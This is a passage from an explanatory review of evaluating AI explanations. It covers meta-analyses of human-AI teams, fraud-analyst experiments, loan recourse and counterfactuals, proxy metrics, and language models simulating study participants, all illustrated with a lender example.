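*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. One experiment can yield several effect sizes, so Guo and colleagues mistakenly cite 370 as the number of studies. The effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

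People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64). If scores are normally distributed, the average person with AI outperformed about 74% of people without it. But on average, people with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people alone outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

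Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the pattern. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People identified 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly on their own and 69% with the AI's help, still below the AI's own score. With photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's advice.

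Seeing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to these results. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to put less effort into both and more into choosing tasks and dividing the work. The finding is a good reason to doubt that explanations generally improve decisions, but the analysis did not test their effect directly. It compared results with and without explanations, often from different experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and models. It also averaged over all kinds of explanation, so helpful and harmful ones may have cancelled out.

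In a much larger follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), people by contrast gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The study used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, from the 171 effect sizes that allowed the comparison).

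That result doesn't show that the explanations caused the gain. The gain is measured against people who had no AI, so it includes the benefit of the AI's answer, and the experiments with explanations may have used better models or easier tasks. The researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

### When random highlighting also helps

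Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments to find out why explanations help with some tasks and not others. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive.

All the explanations helped people detect deception. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points when LIME highlighted the important words (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), by 8 points when people saw two similar reviews (4 to 11), and by 7 points when the experimenters highlighted words at random (3 to 10). On the sentiment task, four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points.

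To account for the difference, Guo and colleagues examined how well people decided unaided. In the deception task, people's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible improvement over ignoring the reviews. An ideal agent that saw those decisions could recover 26% to 39% of the missing value if it also saw the LIME highlighting or the similar reviews. In the sentiment task, almost none of the explanations gave the ideal agent any information beyond what people's own decisions already contained. Guo and colleagues conclude that a pilot study without explanations could have predicted the disappointing result.

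Random highlighting complicates this account because it raised accuracy by 7 points despite carrying no information about whether a review is deceptive. This is consistent with the theory, since an explanation can help people make better use of the text. But if an uninformative explanation can help, a lack of information can't be the whole reason the sentiment explanations failed. How much room people had to improve may matter as much as what the explanation contains.

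The intervals for LIME and random highlighting also overlap, so these figures don't establish that choosing the right words made any difference. People may have read more carefully simply because some words were highlighted. The lender could check for this in its own test of SHAP by adding a third group that sees three factors picked at random from the applicant's file. If that group overturned as many wrongful rejections as the SHAP group, a reminder to check the file might work as well as SHAP and would be less likely to mislead anyone.

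### The same fraud analysts, twice

Two studies with professional fraud analysts show how much an experiment's set-up can change its conclusion. For *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with an online retailer that uses a model to score each purchase for fraud risk and sends uncertain cases to people. Three experienced analysts reviewed such cases, first with only the transaction data, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation as well. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest attributions according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (an attribution method for models made of decision trees).

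Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and the same retailer but made it more realistic. They kept the true fraud rate of 15%, whereas Jesus and colleagues had selected cases so that about half were fraudulent. Analysts could now pass suspicious cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Each condition had 500 transactions instead of 200 or 300. Two new conditions showed placebo explanations, which listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

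| What analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds per case | 2022: accuracy | 2022: revenue lost | 2022: seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
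| Data, score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the first study, the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe that recovery as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues themselves report that it was not. In the second study, the score made analysts both faster and more accurate. Adding explanations slowed them down without significantly improving any measure of their decisions, and the placebo explanations did about as well as the real ones.

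The second study's main measure was lost revenue, because the retailer's two kinds of error have very different costs. With the values the researchers chose, approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, including fees and the further fraud it encourages. Declining a legitimate $100 purchase costs $80 on average, because the customer may give up or shop elsewhere in future. The table gives the total loss as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

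Accuracy would have been a poor measure of performance because only 15% of purchases were fraudulent. An analyst who approved every purchase would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. But if fraudulent and legitimate purchases had the same average value, she would have lost about 13% of the possible revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition.

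The data-only condition's lead in the first study also depended on the artificially high fraud rate. Analysts with only the data caught 36% of frauds and wrongly declined 16% of legitimate purchases. With explanations, they caught fewer frauds (26% to 31%) but also declined fewer legitimate purchases (10% to 13%). If they had made errors at the same rates with only 15% of cases fraudulent, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. This calculation assumes that analysts behave the same way whatever the fraud rate, which is doubtful, since people used to seeing few frauds may approve too many purchases when half the cases are fraudulent.

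The second study was also limited by its size, since at a 15% fraud rate each condition contained only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with the three explanation methods. That drop was not significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real loss of ten points. The analysts also went through the conditions in a fixed order, so they had more practice by the time they saw explanations. That practice should have improved their results with explanations, which makes the lack of any benefit more convincing.

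The analysts felt more certain with explanations. They were certain of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, although LIME had the highest loss of revenue. In interviews, they instead wanted to know how the listed features compared with their past decisions and whether the information was accurate, and they asked for a screen that put the relevant data first.

These studies are several years old and cover three attribution methods at one retailer. Other kinds of explanation may do better. Kenny and colleagues describe two experiments by Valerie Chen and colleagues in which people classified cases with an AI's help. Only those who saw similar past cases, and not those who saw feature attributions, did better overall than people without AI. The lender therefore has reason to compare similar customers with SHAP values as explanations in its own reviews, using the real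 error rate and counting the money or loans at stake.

### Why the smallest change may be the wrong advice

The rejected applicant doesn't have to judge the model's advice on anyone else. If she accepts that the decision was correct, she needs recourse, meaning a change she can make that would get her accepted next time. Most methods look for the counterfactual closest to her present situation. A common measure of distance is

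d(x, x′) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

where x is her application, x′ is the altered one, and dividing by each input's range puts all inputs on the same scale. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, compared this measure with people's preferences. They built an artificial loan dataset in which incomes ran from $10,000 to $500,000 and loans from $1,000 to $50,000. With those ranges, earning $49,000 more counts as no bigger a change than asking to borrow $4,900 less. Each adds 0.1 to the distance, but an applicant could do one today and may never manage the other.

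The formula also doesn't account for whether a change is possible. Many researchers rule out changes to fixed traits, but this excludes only the most obvious impossible changes. *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark for recourse methods, holds sex and age fixed in its test on income data but lets socioeconomic attributes change. It scores methods on whether the change gets the desired result, how large it is, how many features it alters, how close the new profile is to real ones and how long the computation takes. A method could score well on all five measures even if nobody would follow its advice.

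In a pilot study, Choudhury and colleagues showed 20 people 20 pairs of options for a refused applicant. They picked only pairs where plain distance disagreed with their own estimate of how hard each change was, so the results don't apply to recourse options in general. Participants chose the option with the smaller distance over the one the researchers had estimated to be easier about 64% of the time. One said they would rather move from a private employer to the government than borrow less.

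People evidently disagreed about which changes were hard, so the researchers ran a second study to measure this for each of 41 people. Participants first chose between options in 25 imagined refusals. The researchers used these choices to estimate a personal weight for each input, then multiplied each term of the distance by its weight. In a later session, participants preferred the option with the smaller personally weighted distance 80% of the time.

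Participants also had limits beyond which they rejected a change outright. One refused any option that required a credit score above 780, since reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Another thought an income rise of more than 20% would mean finding a new job. These limits may matter more than the weights. The researchers judged both options acceptable to the participant in only 32 of the 369 comparisons designed to find the weights. In those 32, participants chose the option with the smaller personal distance 27 times, or 84%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 68% to 93%. The researchers had also used the same participants' data to develop the model.

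A lender can use this finding without a two-hour interview by asking each refused applicant which changes they would rule out, then searching for the nearest acceptable option among the rest.

### Advice works only if someone follows it

The measure of recommended actions multiplies the chance that an applicant follows the advice by her benefit if she does. Suppose the lender advises 100 refused applicants to earn £10,000 more. Only four manage it, and all four get loans. The lender advises another 100 to ask for £2,000 less. Sixty do, and the lender accepts half of them. The second piece of advice is less reliable for those who follow it, but it produces 30 loans instead of four.

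The distance formula would still be useful if it predicted who follows advice. Tominaga and colleagues tested this in 2024 by asking people in Japan to imagine that a lender had refused them and to rate how willing they were to make five different changes. Two later papers describe the result differently. Kenny and colleagues, who reproduce the original chart, report that distance correlated moderately with willingness to act, while Choudhury and colleagues report no correlation.

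Even in the more favourable account, distance explains only a quarter of the variation in willingness, assuming "moderate" means a correlation of about 0.5. A lender could then use distance to discard extreme suggestions, but not to predict which of two reasonable ones a particular applicant would accept. Willingness is also only a stated intention, and the study did not measure the benefit of following the advice.

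The benefit of recourse can disappear before the applicant reapplies. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) simulates many people competing for limited places over time, and reports that recourse was reliable only under very specific conditions. If a lender had money for 100 loans and gave them to the 100 best applicants, advice to match last month's weakest successful applicant would fail once enough people followed it. A fixed threshold avoids that problem, but the lender may still retrain the model or tighten the threshold while the applicant pays down her debts. The simulations rely on assumptions about how people respond to advice, so they show how recourse can fail but not how often it does.

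Asking people to imagine being refused a loan is a weak substitute for studying people who were refused one. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) points out that a realistic test needs people who feel unfairly treated by a decision in their own lives, which is hard to stage. A lender already has such people among its applicants. It could send every refused applicant the notice the law requires, add different advice for some randomly chosen groups and none for another, and count how many people in each group have a loan a year later.

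### Contesting a decision

Advice on recourse assumes that the applicant's file is correct and the decision rule is acceptable. An applicant who contests the decision disputes at least one of these assumptions, so she needs different information.

Suppose the applicant's real credit utilisation is 25%, but a clerk entered 95%. The lender tells her it would have accepted her if her utilisation had been lower. If she takes this as advice, she may pay off a card she hardly uses, and the wrong figure may still be in her file when she reapplies. To contest the decision, she needs to know the figure on file, where it came from, and where to send proof of the correct one.

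Removing impossible changes can even hide grounds for a complaint. A recourse method that treats sex as fixed will sensibly never suggest changing it, but if the model penalises women, an applicant won't learn this from a list of things she can change. Similarly, her advice may leave out a delinquency she can't undo, even if it belongs to someone with a similar name. If her complaint is that the lender shouldn't penalise short credit histories at all, she needs the reason for the rule, which a counterfactual doesn't provide.

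The two tasks also need separate scores. A high rate of successful reapplications doesn't show that people can challenge the lender's mistakes, because many applicants might qualify after a real change in their circumstances while others never notice an error in their files.

### Connecting information to actions

*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* links information to the actions it should support, based on interviews with nine doctors and five teachers. The researchers showed them a mock-up of an AI system and asked what they would do with it. The doctors had to choose a drug dose, and the teachers had to place students in computer science courses. From the interviews, the researchers compiled 12 categories of information and 60 actions that people took using that information.

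Besides reasons for an output, the categories include where the data came from, how other inputs would change the result, what other users decided, and how to report a problem or get help. Participants most often wanted cross-references to sources they already trusted, such as practice guidelines or state averages. They also cared about what would happen after they reported an error. One doctor wanted an answer to a medical question within about 20 minutes, and a teacher said that a correction that took a semester would come too late to place a student.

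The researchers sort the actions into three groups: using the system, acting outside it (for instance, by consulting a colleague), and mental actions, such as changing one's own beliefs or plans. Mental actions were mentioned 2,190 times, compared with 270 for outside actions and 200 for using the system. This makes the catalogue realistic about how people use explanations, but evaluators still have to do the hardest part. For an action like "understand the variables", they have to decide what someone who understands them would do differently.

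The lender's developer already expects officers to compare a high utilisation figure with the card statement. The categories also help her state her expectations for the applicant's two tasks and what would refute those expectations.

| Task | Information | Expected action | Sign that the expectation is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant tries to qualify | An alternative outcome: the lender would accept her if she asked for £2,000 less | She reapplies for the smaller amount | She doesn't reapply, or the lender refuses her again |
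| Applicant contests the decision | The source of the utilisation figure and a route for support | She sends proof of the correct figure | Applicants with wrong figures on file send nothing |

The researchers suggest revising a system when people act in unexpected ways. In their example, designers expect a risk score to change which cases child-welfare workers investigate, but find that the workers mainly want to discuss cases with colleagues. The designers could then make the information easier to share. Similarly, the lender might find that officers phone applicants instead of comparing figures as planned, and phoning could catch more errors.

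The catalogue has not yet been shown to lead to better explanations, and participants only described what they would do. All 14 were professionals who decide about other people, and none spoke as the patient or the student, so the catalogue is a better starting point for the officer's screen than for the applicant's letter. Before relying on it for the letter, the lender should ask people it has refused what they did next, including those who did nothing.

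## When a cheaper test can stand in for the real task

Following refused applicants takes a year, and testing one explanation method against the loan officers' requirement takes at least 500 hours of officers' time. A lender with twenty candidate methods will therefore look for a proxy measure, a quicker measurement that stands in for performance on the real task. To be useful, a proxy has to rank the methods in the same order as the real task would, for the same people in the same setting. It doesn't have to predict how many errors officers will catch.

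A faithfulness score can fail this condition even if it measures faithfulness perfectly. The table gives invented results for three explanations of disputed rejections and for officers who see no explanation.

| Explanation | Faithfulness score | Error-based rejections overturned |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values for all 40 inputs | 0.95 | 46% |
| The five largest SHAP values | 0.80 | 55% |
| The one entry whose correction would lower the score most | 0.55 | 68% |
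| None | – | 45% |

The full list is the most faithful because it leaves nothing out, but officers can't check 40 entries in ten minutes. The single entry omits most of what the model computed, yet officers who see it know which figure to compare with the applicant's documents. A lender that chose by faithfulness would pick the full list, which is barely better than no explanation, even though only the single entry meets the lender's target of 20 percentage points.

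Even if a proxy ranked the three explanations correctly, it might not show whether the best one was worth using, because there is no faithfulness score for "no explanation". If the lender plans to test a few of the methods on the real task anyway, the proxy only has to keep the best method in that group. Here, choosing the two most faithful explanations would have left out the best one.

Faithfulness metrics can also differ in how they rank explanation methods. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, compared the rankings from various metrics. Several agreed strongly, but two showed no correlation with the others. A lender that has validated one metric therefore can't assume that another is valid too.

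For the legally required notice, by contrast, faithfulness is not a proxy at all, because accuracy is the requirement itself.

### Predicting the model's output

By 2020, many researchers were testing explanations by asking people to predict a model's output or rate their trust in the model. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) checked both measures against real decisions. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, with help from a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a given share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

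In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with explanations.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Own decisions: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
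| Own decisions: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decisions: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

When people predicted the AI's answers, they trusted it more if its explanations showed similar meals, but when they made their own decisions, they trusted it more if its explanations listed ingredients. They also caught fewer of the AI's errors with ingredient lists when making their own decisions. This difference did not appear in the prediction task, even when the AI's explanations were wrong.

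The prediction task would have led a researcher to the right conclusion about overall accuracy, which also did not differ significantly between the two explanations on real decisions. But a researcher who used it to judge appropriate reliance would have missed a gap of 15 percentage points.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from mental effort. People predicting an AI's answer have to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. In a small follow-up consistent with this account, 11 people thought aloud while making real decisions, and eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction experiment. Talking may have made them think harder about the explanations. If so, a standard way of observing users can change which explanation seems best.

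The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. But they compared only two explanations of one simulated AI, so the study shows that these proxies can fail, but not how often. The lender should expect the problem wherever officers are free to ignore an explanation. Officers will read SHAP values if they must predict the model's score from them, but may not look at them during a ten-minute review.

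### Satisfaction against performance

Satisfaction ratings take even less effort to collect. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared them with performance in a study that taught participants two chess tactics. When participants made a wrong move in practice, an assistant recommended the right one. One group got no explanation, another got an empty, or "placebic", one such as "This move is the most advantageous", and the third got an "actionable" one such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Participants then solved new puzzles without help.

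The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so faster solutions with fewer mistakes scored higher. On the test puzzles, the average score was 0.129 with actionable explanations, 0.110 with no explanations and 0.102 with placebic ones. For a puzzle solved in two moves, these scores correspond to about 30, 41 and 48 seconds. Scores with actionable explanations were significantly higher than with placebic ones (p = 0.024), but not significantly higher than with no explanations.

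The groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in their ratings of how much the explanations explained, so a survey alone would have given no reason to prefer the explanations that taught people something.

This evidence is weaker than it may look. About 30 people per group answered the survey, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations, so it may have missed a smaller difference in satisfaction. The researchers also discarded 44% of the test attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes. If they compared individual attempts rather than people, their p-value is probably too low, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. They describe the work as still in progress.

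Ratings are also hard to predict with automated scores. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports that common metrics for counterfactuals correlated only weakly with people's ratings of quality, and that the correlations varied between datasets. Combining several metrics did not reliably help. The metrics may still be useful, since one that correlates weakly with ratings could still predict which advice people follow.

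### Training an algorithm to do the task

Another approach keeps the task and replaces the people. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, call their version SimEvals. It has three steps:

1. Build a set of examples. Each contains what a participant would see, such as a case and its explanation, together with the right answer to the task.
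2. For each explanation method, train an algorithm (the "agent") to give the right answer from that information.
3. Test each agent on new examples. An agent's accuracy shows how much usable information about the answer its examples contain.

They tried this on three tasks and compared the agents with people. One task was to predict a model's output, and LIME ranked first for both the agents and the people. But Buçinca and colleagues warn about this kind of task, so the agreement shows only that one proxy can predict another.

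In the "what if" task, the agent had to predict whether the output would rise if a given feature increased. In the data-fault task, it had to determine whether the training data contained a particular error. The researchers created this error by replacing the ages of some high earners with the average age. For each of these two tasks, they recruited 80 people online, 20 for each kind of information. The table gives accuracy for agents with the most training examples ("what if") or the most cases to examine (data fault). A GAM (generalised additive model) is a readable model that adds up one curve per feature.

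| Information | "What if": agent | "What if": people | Data fault: agent | Data fault: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

In both tasks, the agents identified the explanations that were best for people. LIME was far ahead in the "what if" task but well behind SHAP and GAM in the data-fault task, so no general quality score could have ranked the methods correctly for both.

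Small differences between agents did not predict differences between people. In the "what if" task, the agents did slightly better with SHAP than with GAM, and worst with no explanation. People did best on average with no explanation and worst with SHAP, though none of the differences between people was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to consider only statistically significant gaps between agents and to use the results to decide what to test on people. Simulations can also help researchers design those tests. The agents were less accurate at finding the data fault when they had ten or fewer cases to examine, so the researchers showed people plots of 1,000 cases.

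The method was less informative in a study with professionals. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained agents on the transactions from the 2022 study of fraud analysts. Neither the agents nor the analysts did significantly better with any of the three explanation methods than with the model's score alone. A lender that ran such a simulation first might have looked for more promising explanations before involving analysts.

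But two studies may both find no significant difference simply because both are too small. The agents' average losses were lower with SHAP and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, while the analysts' were higher. Across the four conditions, the rank correlation between agents and analysts was only 0.2. The agents' outputs also predicted an analyst's decision on a particular transaction no better than the fraud model's own score did.

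Martin and colleagues considered whether their agents were just copying the fraud model's score. The agents lost less revenue than the model did, so they must have used something besides the score. It may not have been the model's explanations, because the agents also saw the transaction, and the agent given no explanation also did better than the model.

An agent can also underrate explanations that help people for reasons other than the information they contain. For example, random highlighting helped people detect deceptive hotel reviews, but an agent would learn nothing from it. These simulations are therefore good for finding explanations that contain the information a task requires, but not for testing whether people will notice, understand or need that information.

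### Language models in place of participants

A language model can read the same instructions as a person, so researchers don't have to train an agent for each explanation. Kenny and colleagues had 14 language models complete adapted versions of five human studies, one for each purpose in their framework. They then used rank correlation to compare the order of the conditions in the models' results with the order in the human results. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

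| Purpose | What the language models did | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Rated how likely they were to see a film | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.77 |
| Teaching | Answered new questions after studying examples | 0.71 | 0.57 to 0.82 |
| Reliance | Judged people's incomes, with or without an AI's advice | 0.67 | 0.44 to 0.80 |
| Model improvement | Edited training data to raise a model's accuracy | 0.57 | 0.21 to 0.64 |
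| Recommended actions | Rated their willingness to follow a plan for getting a loan | 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.54 |
| All five | | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.67 |

Overall averages for single models ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. These averages are encouraging, but three of the studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ranked in six ways, so a random ranking has a one-in-six chance of matching people's exactly and an even chance of correlating positively with it. In the teaching study, eight of the 14 models matched people's ranking exactly, well above the two or three expected by chance, although the models' results are not independent because they were trained on similar text.

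The figure for recommended actions is the correlation between how small the changes in a plan were and how willing the language model was to carry it out, so it does not directly measure agreement with people. Kenny and colleagues count a positive correlation as agreement, but if Choudhury and colleagues are right that the original study found no such correlation in people, a positive correlation is a sign of disagreement. The film study has a different weakness, because the people in it, like the language models, only said what they intended to do.

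### When the order survives

Kenny and colleagues also work out when a language model should get the order right despite getting the numbers wrong. Let μ(A) and μ(B) be people's average results with explanations A and B, and let ε(A) and ε(B) be the amounts by which the language model's averages are too high. The order is certain to survive if

|ε(A) − ε(B)| < |μ(A) − μ(B)|

They compare this to measuring two rooms with two badly calibrated thermometers. The warmer room still gets the higher reading if the thermometers' errors differ by less than the temperatures do. Suppose officers overturn 60% of error-based rejections with explanation A and 50% with B, while a language model overturns 85% and 80%. The model's results are 25 and 30 points too high, but A still comes first because these errors differ by only 5 points and the officers' results differ by 10. If officers overturned 58% with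 B and the errors stayed the same, the model would overturn 88% with B and wrongly rank it first.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a large difference in errors does no harm if it favours the better explanation. Checking it requires people's results, which the simulation was meant to replace. A lender can still use it as a warning about close comparisons. In 26 comparisons from four of the studies, more language models reproduced the human order when the gap between people's averages was larger (rank correlation 0.54). Language models are therefore most dependable for differences that a fairly small human study could also detect.

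Language models can fail to reproduce a human ranking when the gaps between the options are small, as happened with model improvement. The models repeated the EXMOS study, in which healthcare professionals' results put the combined dashboard first, the data dashboard second and the model dashboard third. Six of the 14 models matched this order exactly and six matched it partly. The other two, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had correlations of −0.5 with it, although both had correlations of 1 on teaching and reliance. Only five of the 14 had confidence intervals entirely above zero.

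The human ranking is uncertain too, because EXMOS found no significant difference between the data and model dashboards. A language model that reversed those two might be closer to the truth than one that matched the study. Kenny and colleagues also found that only 40 of 420 sampled fourth attempts by language models set a new best accuracy, and 19 of those 40 gained just one correct prediction out of 116. About a fifth of the responses contradicted numbers in the prompt, but these errors were about as common in successful attempts as in unsuccessful ones, so the cause of the disagreement remains unclear.

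A task can also be too easy for a language model. In a second reliance task, the models identified people's professions from short biographies so accurately on their own that explanations could add little. Kenny and colleagues left this task out of their main results. The lender could have the same problem. A language model might compare every entry in a credit file with the applicant's documents in seconds, and so find the mistyped utilisation figure whichever explanation it was given, or without one. Its results would then suggest that explanations don't matter, although a hurried officer might depend on one.

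Running the simulation more often reduces random variation but not this kind of error. With 100 runs, the language models reproduced about 93% of the pairwise orders from their own full results, and with 300 runs about 97%. These figures measure how repeatable the simulated ranking is, and a language model could repeat the same wrong order every time.

### Ratings from a persona

In the teaching, reliance and model-improvement studies, the language models at least did a task with a measurable result. In *XAI-Arena*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) instead had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from five methods on eight qualities, from 1 to 7. Each prompt gave it the persona of a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. The table shows how many points higher each of the other personas' average ratings was than the end user's.

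| Quality | Developer | Data scientist | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 1.84 | 1.75 | 1.34 |
| Overall interpretability | 1.51 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Clarity | 1.21 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Actionability | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.83 |

The gaps are large, partly because of how the prompts were worded. The end-user prompt described someone with "no technical background" who wanted a simple explanation, so low ratings for simplicity were predictable. These ratings may reflect GPT-5.4's associations with that description more than what refused applicants or loan officers would find difficult.

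Fleischhauer and colleagues also had 48 people rate six explanations of one prediction task. For the four text-only explanations, they paired the average human and language-model ratings on each of the eight qualities and found a correlation of 0.69 across the 32 pairs. Much of that correlation could arise because the human and model ratings were both high for clarity and low for transparency, whichever explanation was being rated. To choose between explanations, the lender needs the two sets of ratings to agree on how the explanations differ in a given quality. The correlations within individual qualities ranged from 1 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, each based on only four explanations. The comparison also averaged over the personas, so it did not test whether real developers and end users differ as the personas do.

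Other checks raise doubts about what the ratings measure. Faithfulness ratings had a correlation of only −0.13 with a test that removes important features and measures the change in output. GPT-5.4 saw the explanation, the name of the method and the type of model, but could not run the model to check the explanation. Its high faithfulness ratings for SHAP may therefore partly reflect SHAP's reputation. Its simplicity ratings correlated strongly with those of Claude Opus 4.7 (0.80) but hardly at all with those of Mistral Small 4 (0.09).

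Even if the language model's ratings matched people's perfectly, they would not be evidence that anyone did a task better, because neither the people nor the model did a task, such as overturning a rejection or correcting a file, whose result could be marked right or wrong. Predicting performance from a persona's rating assumes that the persona's rating predicts people's ratings and that people's ratings predict their performance. The food and chess studies give reasons to doubt the second assumption.

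Two fairly strong correlations don't guarantee a third. Suppose that, across the same explanations, the language model's ratings correlate at 0.69 with people's ratings, which correlate at 0.6 with performance. The correlation between the language model's ratings and performance could be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.99.

Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest using the ratings to screen many explanations and decide which ones people should examine, not to replace human evaluation. That is reasonable for finding confusing wording, but a lender that discarded every explanation with a low actionability rating might lose the one that helps its officers most.

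### Properties as hypotheses

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose "task-grounded objective evaluation", which keeps automated measures but requires researchers to test them before using them as proxies. Researchers would test whether a property such as stability or brevity is desirable for a particular task, rather than assume, as they often do, that it always is. They would still need studies with people, both to validate the measure and to check important results later.

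Stability in the lender's case is an example. Because approximate SHAP values can vary between runs, an officer who reopens a file may see different factors at the top. The lender could test whether this matters by showing one group of officers newly sampled values each time they reopen a file, and another group the same values each time. Both groups' explanations would be equally accurate on average, so a difference in the errors the officers catch would come from stability. If there were no difference, stability would be a poor proxy for this task, though it could still matter to the auditor who compares explanations from January and June.

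The proposal also helps explain why practitioners make little use of existing metrics. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 34 people, only 35% had used quantitative measures to evaluate explanations. The researchers attribute this to the lack of any proven link between the measures and practitioners' work. They suggest working with specialists in human-computer interaction to establish such links, but do not give a detailed procedure.

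### How to validate a proxy, and when to do it again

A lender could validate a proxy in six steps:

1. Fix the task, the people, the setting and the measure of success, as in the requirement for disputed rejections.
2. Choose at least five explanations that differ widely on the proxy, and add a group with no explanation.
3. Calculate the proxy for each explanation and write down the predicted order before anyone does the task.
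4. Have officers do the real task, with each officer assigned to one group at random.
5. Compare the two orders, ignoring pairs whose results on the task are too close to tell apart. Check separately whether the proxy would have kept the best explanation.
6. Repeat the comparison with a few new explanations that played no part in choosing the proxy.

The number of explanations matters because a useless proxy has a one in six chance of ranking three explanations correctly, but only a one in 120 chance of ranking five correctly. The sixth step guards against lucky matches that come from trying many metrics. If a lender tries thirty useless metrics, unrelated to one another, on the same five explanations, the chance that at least one ranks them correctly is about 22%.

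Validating a proxy takes longer than testing a single explanation. By the earlier calculation, the decisions on sound rejections take 250 hours per group, so five explanations and a group without one need 1,500 hours, not counting the sixth step. Testing all twenty of the lender's candidates directly would take 5,250 hours, so a proxy that works could save a great deal of time. If the lender had only five candidates, validation would save no time, because the real test would already have shown which was best.

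A proxy validated on experienced officers may fail for trainees, who need more guidance on what to check. A proxy validated on disputed rejections may fail when officers review all rejections, because errors are rarer there and false alarms matter more. Validation on feature attributions is not evidence that the proxy works for counterfactuals. The lender should repeat the validation when the users, cases or type of explanation change, and when a new scoring model makes different kinds of mistakes. If the proxy is a language model hosted by another company, an update can change the results even if the lender changes nothing.

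A proxy can also stop working because people start to aim for it. Suppose shorter explanations helped officers in the validation study, so the lender's developer starts shortening every explanation to improve its score. Eventually she will cut the entry that officers need, and the score will still go up. The lender should therefore test the winning explanation on the real task before using it, and keep testing a small random sample of the explanations that the proxy rejects.

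## From the task to the needed properties and a choice of method

A lender that has stated its task and its measure of success still has to choose an explanation method. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners why they had picked a method for a recent project, 53% said it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% said it was popular, and only 29% said rigorous research supported it. Respondents could give more than one reason. The published answers don't include suitability for the task, so the survey can't show how many respondents chose a method on that basis.

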